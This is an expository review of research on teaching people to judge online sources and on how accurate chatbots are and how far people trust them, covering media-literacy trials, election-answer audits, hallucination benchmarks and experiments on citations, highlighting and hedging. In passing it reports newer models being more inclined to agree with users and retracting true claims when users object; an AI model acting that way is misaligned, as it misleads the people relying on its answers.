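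The method can reach large classes with little teaching time. Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation* describes a government course at Georgia State University in which 3,488 students took tests before and after 150 minutes of online lessons. Their scores rose by 18 percent, a smaller proportional gain than in the nutrition course, though the tests may have differed.

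*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 controlled studies of lessons in judging sources, with 17,120 participants. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, which would put a typical student who had the lessons ahead of about 66 percent of those who hadn't. Lessons in lateral reading had the largest average effect, at 0.55, but the difference between them and the other methods combined could be due to chance. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small harm to a very large benefit.

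The average effect of lessons depends on what researchers measured. Students' searching improved by 0.51 standard deviations, but their judgement of whether a source was credible, which matters more for deciding what to believe, improved by only 0.29.

Even these averages may be too high. Fendt and colleagues think it unlikely that researchers left many disappointing results unpublished, but one of their own checks suggests otherwise. About 51 percent of the results were statistically significant, but judging by how strong those results were, only about 16 percent of all the tests researchers ran should have been. A gap that wide usually means that some nonsignificant results are missing. However, when Fendt and colleagues corrected the average effect by another method, it fell only to 0.36.

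### Tips, games and longer courses

A list of tips takes a minute to read, compared with an hour for a lesson. In 2017 Facebook showed users in several countries tips on spotting false news, such as being sceptical of headlines and looking closely at web addresses. In a study published in 2020, Andrew Guess and his colleagues tested these tips in the United States and India. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5 percent in a national American sample and by 17.5 percent among highly educated Indians online. They had no detectable effect in a largely rural part of northern India where few people used social media.

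Games take longer and require more effort from the player. In *Bad News*, which Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden helped create, the player runs a fake-news operation and wins followers by impersonating experts, stirring up emotions and spreading conspiracy theories. The designers compare the game to a vaccine, because a weak dose of manipulation is supposed to help people resist the real thing. Like the Institute's seven devices, the game teaches people to recognise manipulative techniques. Players then rate the reliability of posts that do or don't use them.

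Such tests reward a different skill from lateral reading. *Measuring what matters* criticises one in which people rated screenshots of invented tweets and couldn't look anything up. One tweet, meant as an example of polarising language, blamed left-wing extremist groups around the world for economic damage and cited a UN report. But the magazine *Foreign Policy* had published a similar headline, calling far-right extremism a global problem. A player who rejected that headline for its style would be rejecting a reputable source.

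Researchers have tried both a short lesson and a long course in the Indian state of Bihar. In an experiment with 1,224 people during the 2019 national election, Sumitra Badrinathan gave adults there about an hour of in-person training. On average, they became no better at identifying false stories, and supporters of the ruling party became worse at identifying false stories that favoured it.

In 2025, Badrinathan, Priyadarshi Amar, Simon Chauchard and Florian Sichart published a much larger trial, run with a state agency, of about 13,500 schoolchildren in 583 villages. Those who took a four-month course on health misinformation became better than the others at telling true claims from false ones. They also relied more on science and less on unreliable news sources. The longer course may explain the better result, but the two trials also differed in subject and in the participants' ages. Teenagers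 probably have less reason to defend their beliefs about remedies than adults have to defend their political views during an election campaign.

### Better judgement or just more doubt?

The tips that Guess and his colleagues tested made people less likely to believe false headlines and, to a lesser extent, true ones, so people got better at telling the two apart. In the American sample, the share of false headlines that people rated as accurate fell from 32 to 24 percent. If one headline in ten is false, that saves a reader less than one mistake per hundred headlines. A drop of nine-tenths of a percentage point in her acceptance of true headlines would cancel the benefit.

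Emma Hoes and her colleagues examined this side effect in 2024, in three online experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. All three reduced belief in false claims but also made true claims seem less credible. Participants read the claims soon after the warnings, so the experiments may overstate how much doubt people carry into ordinary reading.

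Researchers disagree more sharply about games. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed data from five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19, using the signal-detection method that Gawronski and colleagues recommend. They found that the games had made players more inclined to call everything false, but no better at telling true news from false.

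Almog Simchon and his colleagues, including van der Linden, reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Using signal-detection methods, they analysed 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants and found that such "inoculation" made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical in general. Their analysis covers far more data than the five earlier studies and makes it hard to argue that all such training teaches only doubt, though it doesn't show that every game works. A 2024 experiment found that players' discernment improved more when the game included exercises with feedback on whether their answers were right. Without such feedback, players who have just spent 15 minutes on deceptive content have little reason to learn what reliable news looks like.

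A broader meta-analysis of 49 media literacy experiments, by Guanxiong Huang, Wufan Jia and Wenting Yu (2024), found that the lessons improved discernment by an average of 0.76 standard deviations but reduced belief in misinformation by only 0.27. If the lessons had taught only doubt, one would expect belief in misinformation to fall by more than discernment improved. However, the two averages come from different sets of studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

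Lessons in lateral reading should be less prone to this problem, because looking up a source can show that it is reliable. McGrew (2023) reviewed the research and concluded that such lessons can help people assess credible information as well as identify misinformation. The answers to the Wikipedia question support her conclusion, but tests made up mostly of dubious sources, like the one in Lincoln, can't clearly show whether the lessons help people assess credible ones.

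Pfänder and Altay found that people already reject false news slightly better than they accept true news, which suggests teaching them to recognise reliable news. Sacha Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Hoes tried this in 2024 with 3,919 Americans. Some read the usual tips for spotting false news, others read tips for recognising reliable news, and a third group read a mixture. All three sets of tips improved people's ability to tell true news from false by similar amounts. The usual tips mainly reduced belief in false stories, while the tips about reliable news mainly increased belief in true ones and also raised trust in traditional media. When three-quarters of the stories were true, which is closer to what people normally see, the mixture worked best.

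Warnings often make people sceptical of everything, but teachers can avoid much of this by showing them what to believe as well as what to doubt.

### After the lesson

The effects of short interventions fade. In the study by Guess and his colleagues, the improvement was still measurable several weeks later among the Americans but not the Indians. Rakoen Maertens and his colleagues found in 2021 that the effect of *Bad News* lasted at least three months if researchers kept testing people, but otherwise faded within two months. The repeated tests probably served as practice.

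The effects of longer courses seem to last better. In Bihar, the children who took the course were still ahead four months after it ended, and were also better at judging political claims, which the course hadn't covered. In Ukraine, the non-profit IREX trained about 15,000 adults to judge the news. Eighteen months later, participants were 13 percent more likely than a comparison group to identify and analyse a fake news story correctly. But IREX hadn't assigned people to the training at random, and those who sign up for such a course may already be more careful readers.

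It is much less certain whether people use these skills when nobody is testing them. Students taking a test know that a source needs checking, but at home they have to notice that for themselves. In a study of 2,278 Canadian school students, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023) found that even before the lessons, students said they preferred some lateral-reading strategies, but they rarely used them. Guess and his colleagues examined some participants' web browsing records and found no measurable change in their visits to false-news sites after they read the tips.

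The parents of the children in Bihar also became better at telling true claims from false ones without taking the course, presumably because the children talked about what they had learned. This is the most encouraging sign that such lessons spread. The researchers measured the improvement with survey questions, so it remains unknown whether these families also changed which phone messages they believed and passed on.

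## Chatbots: how accurate they are and how far people trust them

Lateral reading begins with finding out who is behind a website. Knowing that OpenAI runs ChatGPT and Google runs Gemini is little help in deciding whether a particular answer is true. A measured error rate would help more, and many organisations have published one. Their figures for 2025 and 2026 range from about 4 percent to 90 percent, mainly because the organisations count different things.

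### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of chatbots. For their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 45 percent of the answers to a common set of 30 questions had at least one significant problem, which roughly means one that could seriously mislead a reader.

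The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31 percent of answers. An answer could be entirely true and still fail on sourcing because it cited nothing or cited a page that didn't support it. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20 percent of answers. This figure is closer to a measure of reliability, though a long answer counted as inaccurate even if only one of its claims was wrong. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly with sourcing, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the others. All four chatbots had similar rates of significant inaccuracies, between 18 and 22 percent.

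The journalists didn't put their own stories through the same test, so the study has no human error rate to compare with the chatbots'. The older newspaper studies can't provide one because they counted errors differently. Maier's interviewees found factual errors in 48 percent of stories, but they included small mistakes that the broadcasters would not have called significant.

The chatbots did much better on some questions than on others. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 48 percent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?", 47 percent of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, and 9 percent of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The chatbots had particular trouble with fast-changing stories. More than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named him as the current pope in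 at least one answer, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025 from the free versions of the chatbots, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. By the time they published the results in October, OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default. The chatbots had also improved since a similar BBC test in December 2024, with the share of answers the BBC judged to have a significant problem falling from 51 to 37 percent. Counting only inaccuracy, the share fell from 31 to 25 percent, which could be due to chance, since the BBC judged just 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

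### Eight failure rates for election answers

Several organisations tested chatbots on American elections in 2026, and their results depended heavily on how they defined an error. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes how *The Washington Post* had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every American county. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) covers a study of questions about voting.

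The most detailed results come from *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, which ran common searches about candidates and voting rules on seven chatbots and AI search tools.

| What counted as a failure | Share of answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Election answer with an error, bias or poor choice of sources | 90% | Bloomberg Government, May |
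| Voter guide that didn't give the congressional district | 48% | Schaul and Duncan, October |
| Election answer with at least one factual error | nearly 36% | Bloomberg Government, May |
| Incomplete or outdated answer about voting | nearly 33% | Nix, September |
| Answer about how to vote with an outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% | Gardner, October |
| Any election answer with a clear error or misleading claim | 10.9% | Gardner, October |
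| Answer about how to vote that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline | 5.9% | Gardner, October |
| Any election answer with a clear factual error | 5.1% | Gardner, October |

The 90 percent figure can include answers that are entirely true but rely on poor sources, while the 5.9 percent figure covers only answers that could mislead someone trying to vote. None of these figures measures the share of claims that are false. The tasks also differ, since a voter guide contains many names and races and so has more chances for error than an answer about a deadline.

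Averages across products are also misleading. On questions about how to vote, Gardner reports outdated or inaccurate facts in about a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary website. The chatbots also failed to answer 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

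### When a model admits it doesn't know

The lowest of the recent figures is 4.2 percent, the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions from the company Artificial Analysis (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). No other model that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly had a lower rate.

When Artificial Analysis introduced the test in 2025, it defined the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right. On most of the others, the model declined to answer. Suppose a model with a rate of 4.2 percent gets 45 of 100 questions right. It gives wrong answers to about two of the other 55. Someone who believed every answer it gave would be right about 95 percent of the time, but the model would have answered fewer than half the questions.

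Suppose another model gets 60 questions right, gives wrong answers to 32 and declines the other eight. It gets more questions right than the first model, but its hallucination rate is 80 percent, and someone who believed all its answers would be right only 65 percent of the time.

The first model would do badly on a test that counted only correct answers, because it would fail 55 percent of the questions. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports a similar result, with major models failing to answer financial questions correctly in 57 percent of cases. Readers can't judge how dangerous such a failure rate is without knowing how many of the failures were confident mistakes.

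An update can make a chatbot answer more questions but less reliably. The EBU and BBC cite NewsGuard's tests of leading chatbots on topics in the news. The chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had begun searching the web. Over the same year, the share of answers containing false information nearly doubled.

Other faults have largely disappeared. A Stanford study, described in the Russian magazine TechInsider, examined weaknesses that researchers had reported in language models. Nearly half had vanished, on average 16 months after the first paper about each. The newest models hardly ever invented references, though they had become more inclined to agree with the user.

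Voss cites a tracker that had found 1,598 American court cases involving AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. Without a count of how often lawyers use chatbots, this increase can't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse. The number of cases also rises when more lawyers use chatbots and when judges look harder for fakes, and some of the lawyers will have used older models.

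### What people tell pollsters

People who use chatbots for news trust that news far more than other people do. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, found that 44 percent of users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. Overall, 20 percent of people trust news from chatbots, while 37 percent trust most news. About 10 percent of people use chatbots for news each week, so more than three-quarters of those who trust news from chatbots must be non-users.

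Experience may teach people to trust chatbots, but people who already trust them are also more likely to try them. Use also tends to be higher in countries where trust is higher. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a correlation in which trust accounts for 81 percent of the variation in use between countries. In Britain, 4 percent of people use chatbots for news and only 6 percent trust them, according to Press Gazette. These figures don't show whether people trust chatbots as much as they should, because they combine chatbots and topics that differ greatly in reliability.

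How much people say they trust chatbots also depends on what they are asked. In a BBC survey published in 2025, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, about six times the share who trusted news from chatbots a year later. Trust probably didn't fall that far in a year. People may think of an everyday task when asked about summaries, and of politics when asked about news.

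In a survey across 27 countries and territories, 42 percent of people who used chatbots for news said they click through to the original source, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Among all respondents, 4 percent said they always or often click through from a chatbot, compared with 19 percent from search engines and 17 percent from social media. These percentages include people who never get news that way, and only 9 percent of respondents used chatbots for news, so the 4 percent does not show that chatbot users rarely check what they are told. If 45 percent of respondents used search engines for news, the share of those users who click through would also be 42 percent.

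People may overstate how often they click links. When Pew recorded people's browsing, they clicked a link inside a Google AI summary in 1 percent of visits. People who take up chatbots later may also check less than early users, who are unusually keen on news. In the survey, 38 percent of early users counted as "news lovers", compared with 22 percent of all respondents.

Of the chatbot users who click through, 44 percent say they do so to verify the news and 43 percent to learn more about the source. Users of search engines and social media give these reasons less often. But a third of chatbot users ask the chatbot itself whether a news source is reliable. They use it much as other people might use NewsGuard, but NewsGuard publishes its criteria and the evidence for each score.

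### Chatbots against Google and Wikipedia

Experiments, unlike surveys, can show what people do with a wrong answer. Most experiments that compare chatbots with older sources used models that companies have since replaced, so their error rates are out of date. Their findings about how people react to errors are more likely to still hold.

In 2023 Sofia Spatharioti and her colleagues at Microsoft had people research cars with either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on a language model. People using the language model finished faster, asked fewer questions and enjoyed the task more. They chose about as accurately as the search engine users when the tool's information was correct, but they tended to rely on it even when it was wrong.

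Martin Huschens and his colleagues tested credibility that year with about 600 people. They showed participants texts written by people or by a language model, laid out to look like ChatGPT, Wikipedia or plain text. Neither the layout nor the true author made much difference to how credible participants found the texts, although they rated the language model's writing as clearer and more engaging. The layout should have mattered if readers trusted Wikipedia more because it has editors, or trusted ChatGPT less because it makes things up.

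Yongnam Jung and colleagues asked in 2024 whether people trust ChatGPT as much as Google and Wikipedia. They held interviews and focus groups with only 14 people, so the study can show why some users trust ChatGPT but not how common those reasons are.

Kerstin Mayerhofer, Rob Capra and David Elsweiler (2025) watched 22 people work on health questions using an interface with both web search and a chatbot. The chatbot was neither much better nor much worse than search. People often trusted an answer from either tool, but especially from the chatbot, because it was easy to get and looked complete. Some ended up more confident in a wrong answer than when they started.

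These studies are small or dated, but in all of them people's trust responded more to convenience than to accuracy. The students who clicked on Google's top result regardless of its content did much the same, although they could go back and try the second result.

### The five checks applied to a chatbot

Magnus argues that many of the checks readers apply to other sources work poorly on chatbots. He drew most of his examples from the ChatGPT of 2023, which couldn't look anything up unless the user had a version connected to the web. Current chatbots search the web and cite pages, and many can run programs, so each part of his argument needs reassessing.

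He thinks authority is the first check to fail. Like several other writers, he calls chatbots' output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. In 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had cited were real, and it answered that it had found them in legal databases, which it could not access.

A chatbot that can open the database, however, can pass on the authority of a court's own record, provided it reports the record correctly. It can also judge other sources. In a 2026 test, when asked about a petition in Taiwan, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. But in the same test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. A reader who relied on the magazine's name would have believed the story.

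Magnus's argument about style is stronger. Chatbots learn to write like experts whether or not they get the facts right, which breaks the usual link between sounding like an expert and knowing the subject. Improving the models doesn't make style a useful cue again, because their wrong answers are as well written as their right ones.

He thinks that plausibility still helps people reject absurd answers but isn't evidence that the remaining answers are right. People usually say when they are guessing, whereas a chatbot may state a guess in the same tone as a fact. Models that decline to answer instead of guessing have weakened this objection. If a chatbot does this reliably, the fact that it has answered is some evidence that the answer is right.

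Magnus tested the track-record check with the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science whose name appears in only a handful of papers. When he asked ChatGPT about the thesis directly, it had no information. When he asked about a well-known related argument first, it answered that question well and then made up an account of the thesis. One version credited the idea to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, though neither Popper nor Lewis is in the thesis's name. Someone who knew the related argument and tested ChatGPT on it would have trusted ChatGPT just before it gave a false answer.

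A chatbot with web search could probably find those papers today, but the problem remains that people test a source on what they already know. In the broadcasters' study, the chatbots did best on questions many readers can answer themselves, such as where Elon Musk comes from, and worst on disputed or changing subjects, where readers most need help. Readers who test a chatbot on familiar facts therefore learn little about how accurate it is on those harder subjects.

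Magnus argues that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, adds little as a cross-check. Recent evidence partly supports him. Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots' mistakes about elections often came from websites that seemed to be AI-generated, so two chatbots that agree may have drawn on the same bad page. Asking a chatbot again can still help if the request makes it re-examine the evidence and sources, as Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, recommends. He finds that the second answer is usually better, but it isn't an independent opinion.

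### Does a chatbot have a model of the world?

Magnus claims that a chatbot has a model of discourse but "no model of the world". For example, it has learned how people talk about chess but doesn't represent the board, so it may play well for a while and then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer.

Magnus considers a serious objection based on a 2023 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a language model only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. The model learned to suggest legal moves, and they found that it had formed an internal representation of the state of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's choice of moves changed to match, which showed that it was using the representation. Magnus replies that such a representation is only a virtual model inside a model of discourse. A chatbot's training text also covers the history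 of the game and Shakespeare's *Othello*, and any of this could cause it to make mistakes.

This reply contains a large concession. If training on text alone can produce a working representation of a board, then learning from text doesn't prevent a chatbot from representing the things the text is about. Only testing can show how reliably it uses such representations. Magnus was right that interference from other text can cause mistakes, but how often it does varies between models and subjects.

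Tools weaken the claim further. Magnus wrote that finding genuine quotations and citations calls for "ordinary database operations" rather than a language model. Current chatbots can carry out such operations, and can also run calculations in a program whose result doesn't depend on how people talk about arithmetic. The language model still determines when to use a tool and how to report the result, and it can make errors in doing either. For example, Copilot had the date of the pope's death but still named him as pope.

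Even if a chatbot has no beliefs, that alone can't make it untrustworthy in the plain sense Magnus uses. His example of justified trust is a shop's website, which doesn't care whether the product is in stock. He trusts the site because he has reason to think its listings usually match what is in the stockroom. To be justified in trusting a chatbot, a person would likewise need reason to think its answers are usually right for the kind of question being asked.

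### Reliable but unsafe

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) accepts that chatbots are generally reliable but argues that people shouldn't trust them. He argues that they can't warrant the kind of trust we place in people, because a trustworthy informant has to believe what she tells us. He also argues that they don't warrant even the kind of trust we place in objects, such as a parachute.

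That argument depends on the difference between reliability and safety. An outcome is safe, in his sense, if it could not easily have failed to happen. He imagines a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but has a flaw that makes it nearly fail at every jump. This parachute is reliable but unsafe, and nobody should trust it.

Pritchard argues that knowledge also requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Someone who concludes from the long odds that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know, because such papers take great care over lottery results. Pritchard compares chatbots to the woman reasoning from the odds. Their answers are usually true because they imitate experts, but they are produced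 without regard to whether they are true, so they could easily be false. On his view, trusting a chatbot therefore can't by itself give anyone knowledge, but checking its answer against independent evidence can.

The parachute example may be persuasive largely because of the failure rate it uses. A parachute that failed once in 100 jumps would kill a regular skydiver fairly soon, whatever caused the failure. A parachute that nearly failed every time but actually failed only once in a billion jumps would be a better choice than a sturdier one that failed once in a thousand.

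Pritchard also treats generative AI as a single source, but his newspaper example concerns only one kind of fact, lottery results. Newspapers may be safe on those, but Maier's interviewees found errors in nearly half of local stories. If errors on some subjects made a source unsafe on all of them, newspapers would be unsafe too. If we judge each kind of question separately, a chatbot can be unsafe on the Myanmar death toll, which it might easily have got wrong, and still be safe on a fact that thousands of reliable pages agree on.

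His diagnosis of the errors also fits older chatbots better than current ones. He points to invented sources, which the newest models rarely produce, and to chatbots retracting false claims as soon as a user objects. But chatbots that tend to agree with users may retract true claims too, so retractions are weak evidence about how they produced the original answer. Many current mistakes come from bad web pages, as many human mistakes do.

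His practical advice is sounder than his general verdict. Someone who asks a chatbot for a voter registration deadline has good reason to want an answer that couldn't easily be wrong, and can get one from the election office's website. For a question asked out of passing curiosity, a chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time is useful, whether or not its answers count as knowledge.

### The cost of disbelief

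People who distrust chatbots have to get their answers elsewhere, and those sources may be worse. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines in July. With NewsGuard, NPR took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. For each, it wrote a neutral question about whether the event had happened and another based on the premise that it had, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

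Six chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and were less likely than search engines to fail completely. The comparison favored the search engines, because a page of results passed if even one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood. That link could be below several bad ones, and experiments with reordered results suggest that many people would never have clicked it. AI summaries in search did worse than the links.

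The test used only 15 stories, and Google objected that people rarely ask such questions. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims even after the charity had published articles about them. But the experiments by Aslett and colleagues showed that ordinary searching often makes people more likely to believe a false story. Someone who cautiously avoids a chatbot and pastes a false story's headline into a search engine instead may well end up worse informed.

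Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have advised voters to use an internet search instead of AI tools, but that the tools were becoming more accurate. He added that most voters won't spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office.

How much a reader should doubt a chatbot's answer depends on the chatbot and the question. In Gardner's results, 5.1 percent of all election answers had a clear factual error, so by that measure the odds that an answer was right were about 19 to 1. If doubting a right answer is as bad as believing a wrong one, doubting some answers would help only readers who were at least 19 times as likely to doubt a wrong answer as a right one, and few people are that discerning. For Claude's answers about how to vote, the odds were only about 2 to 1, so even a moderately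 discerning reader would gain by doubting some of them. A voter who trusted chatbots equally in both cases would trust them too much in the second or too little in the first.

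## Source links, stated confidence, warnings and corrections in chatbot answers

A voter can't look up a chatbot's error rate before every question, so she needs cues in the answer itself to judge how far to believe it. Chatbot companies have borrowed such cues from older sources. They add links, as Wikipedia does, have the chatbot state how confident it is, and warn that it can make mistakes. Any of these cues can raise or lower people's trust, but a cue makes trust better calibrated only if it affects trust in right and wrong answers differently, for example by making people doubt the wrong ones more.

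### Links and labels

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested several of these cues at once. In January 2024 they collected Google's AI search answers to nine queries, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. That spring they showed the answers to 4,927 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender and ethnicity.

One group of about 800 people saw each answer without links and learned that AI had written it. A second group saw the same words laid out as an ordinary Google result, and the researchers told them, falsely, that AI had not written them. Four more groups saw the AI version with one addition, which was either links, coloured highlighting, ratings supposedly from other users, or an explanation of how AI search works. Everyone rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, on a scale from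 1 to 7, and how willing they would be to share it with a friend. The table shows how far each group's average differed from that of people who saw the plain AI answer:

| How the answer appeared | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| As AI, with links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| As AI, with highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| As AI, with other users' ratings | +0.02 | +0.02 |
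| As AI, with an explanation | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The AI label barely changed trust. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled participants among the groups, a gap at least as large as the observed 0.04 appeared 27 percent of the time, so the label may have had no effect on trust at all. It did make people less willing to share the answers. Perhaps some people believe an AI answer but would rather not pass it on.

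The effect of links on trust is more likely to be real, though it was also small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. To test whether it depended on the quality of the links, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a bad one, usually a dead link and sometimes a working link to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page than people who didn't, but there was no sign that they noticed the bad ones.

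This was a gentle test, because any other links in the answer still worked. It shows that people don't check every link, but not that they would keep trusting an answer after finding a dead link.

Li and Aral left two queries out of this comparison because Google's own answers already contained mistakes. Its answer about government policy to fight inflation included higher public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and linked to an article about seven ways that governments fight deflation. A reader could have spotted the problem from the article's title alone. Yet adding the links significantly raised people's trust in this answer, while it did so for only two of the other eight answers.

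People might check more carefully when they care about the question. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw answers with no citations, some with one and some with five. Citations raised trust, and one raised it as much as five. Some participants unknowingly got citations from other people's questions, and these raised trust less than relevant ones did. Li and Aral's result was different, probably because here all of an answer's citations were irrelevant, so anyone who looked at one could tell.

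People checked a citation in just under 10 percent of the answers that had citations, and a check meant only holding the cursor over a citation number to see the web address. They had less trust in the answers they checked than in the ones they didn't. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

Ding and colleagues chose the relevant citations in this experiment by searching Google for the text of each answer and attaching the top results. Even these citations therefore did not show where an answer came from. This method can make a false answer look well supported, because searching for a false claim's own words tends to find pages that repeat it, as Aslett and colleagues showed.

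### Do the links support the answers?

Links could help even readers who never open them, if chatbots linked mainly to pages that support what they write. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested whether four AI search engines did this. Citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The engines whose answers people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations, though four engines are too few to establish a pattern.

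Later audits of newer systems also found many statements that the cited sources didn't support. Kevin Wu and his colleagues reported in 2025 that this was true of about 30 percent of GPT-4o's statements when it searched the web to answer medical questions. Oumi found the same problem in Google's summaries, even when the answers were correct. The audits used different questions and standards, so they can't show whether citations are getting better.

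Oumi's result also shows why a link is a poor guide to whether an answer is true. A chatbot can give a right answer but link to a page that doesn't support it, and a careful reader who checks the page may then reject something true. Opening links helps most when the page is itself the authority on the question, such as an election office's page on a registration deadline.

### Ratings from other users

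Li and Aral showed some participants a line under each answer giving the percentage of users who had supposedly found such information helpful. They drew the percentages at random, either from 65 to 95 or from 5 to 35. Answers with low percentages scored 0.21 points lower for trust than answers with high ones. The average in the table is close to zero because the effects of high and low percentages largely cancelled out.

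People's trust therefore followed numbers unrelated to accuracy. Real ratings would contain some information, but most people who rate an answer as helpful cannot know whether it is true. Sperber and colleagues described this problem, in which people accept a reputation mainly because others have.

### Marking the doubtful parts

A chatbot could help readers more by showing which parts of an answer to doubt. Li and Aral tried this by adding colours by hand, with green for statements that had a valid source and orange for claims that other web pages contradicted. Participants saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange.

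Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and Li and Aral conclude that it does so "whether that confidence is high or low". Their figures don't fully support this. No answers had only green marks, and answers with only orange marks scored 0.34 points lower than those with both colours. If people saw about equal numbers of each kind, answers with both colours must have scored about the same as unmarked answers, and orange-only answers about 0.33 points lower. So orange marks seem to have reduced trust, and adding green ones seems to have restored it.

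In a different experiment, highlighting clearly helped people avoid mistakes. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to use a search tool built on a language model to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In the last of three tasks, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement. On that task, 26 percent of people who saw no highlighting chose the right car, compared with 53 percent of those who saw doubtful numbers marked in red and 58 percent of those who also saw more certain numbers marked in green.

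The highlighting worked mostly by prompting people to ask again. Among people who began the last task by asking the tool for the whole comparison at once, 15 out of 31 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 out of 19 without it. Yet people who saw the highlighting didn't rate the tool as significantly less reliable. A cue can evidently change what people do about a particular number without changing how much they say they trust the source.

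The results of the two experiments differ partly because Spatharioti and colleagues gave people a way to resolve their doubts. In the last task, they gave the tool the correct measurements for every query after the first, so asking again usually helped. Li and Aral's participants did not have to answer a question correctly. Those in the highlighting group had no links to follow and could respond to an orange mark only by giving the answer a lower score. They also spent about five seconds less on each page than people who saw plain answers, so they may have used the colours as a substitute for reading.

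The stakes matter too. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that people relied less on an AI system's wrong answers when they could earn a bigger bonus by doing the task properly. Someone about to buy a car has more reason to follow up a red mark than someone filling in a survey.

The success of highlighting also depended on marking the right numbers. The car-search tool coloured a number red if the model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less, and the researchers had chosen a task in which the errors were likely to be in that range. But a model can also give a wrong number a high probability, and the green mark would then mislead users. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of programmers which found that marking the code people were likely to change worked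 better than marking the code the model had given a low probability.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. In a study by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *I'm Not Sure, But…*, 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and most of these people had help from a fictional AI search engine. When some of its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

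Kim and colleagues had attached the hedges at random to right and wrong answers, so a hedge could not help people tell which answers were wrong. It could only make them more cautious. The improvement seems to have come from people accepting fewer of the wrong answers rather than from better calibration.

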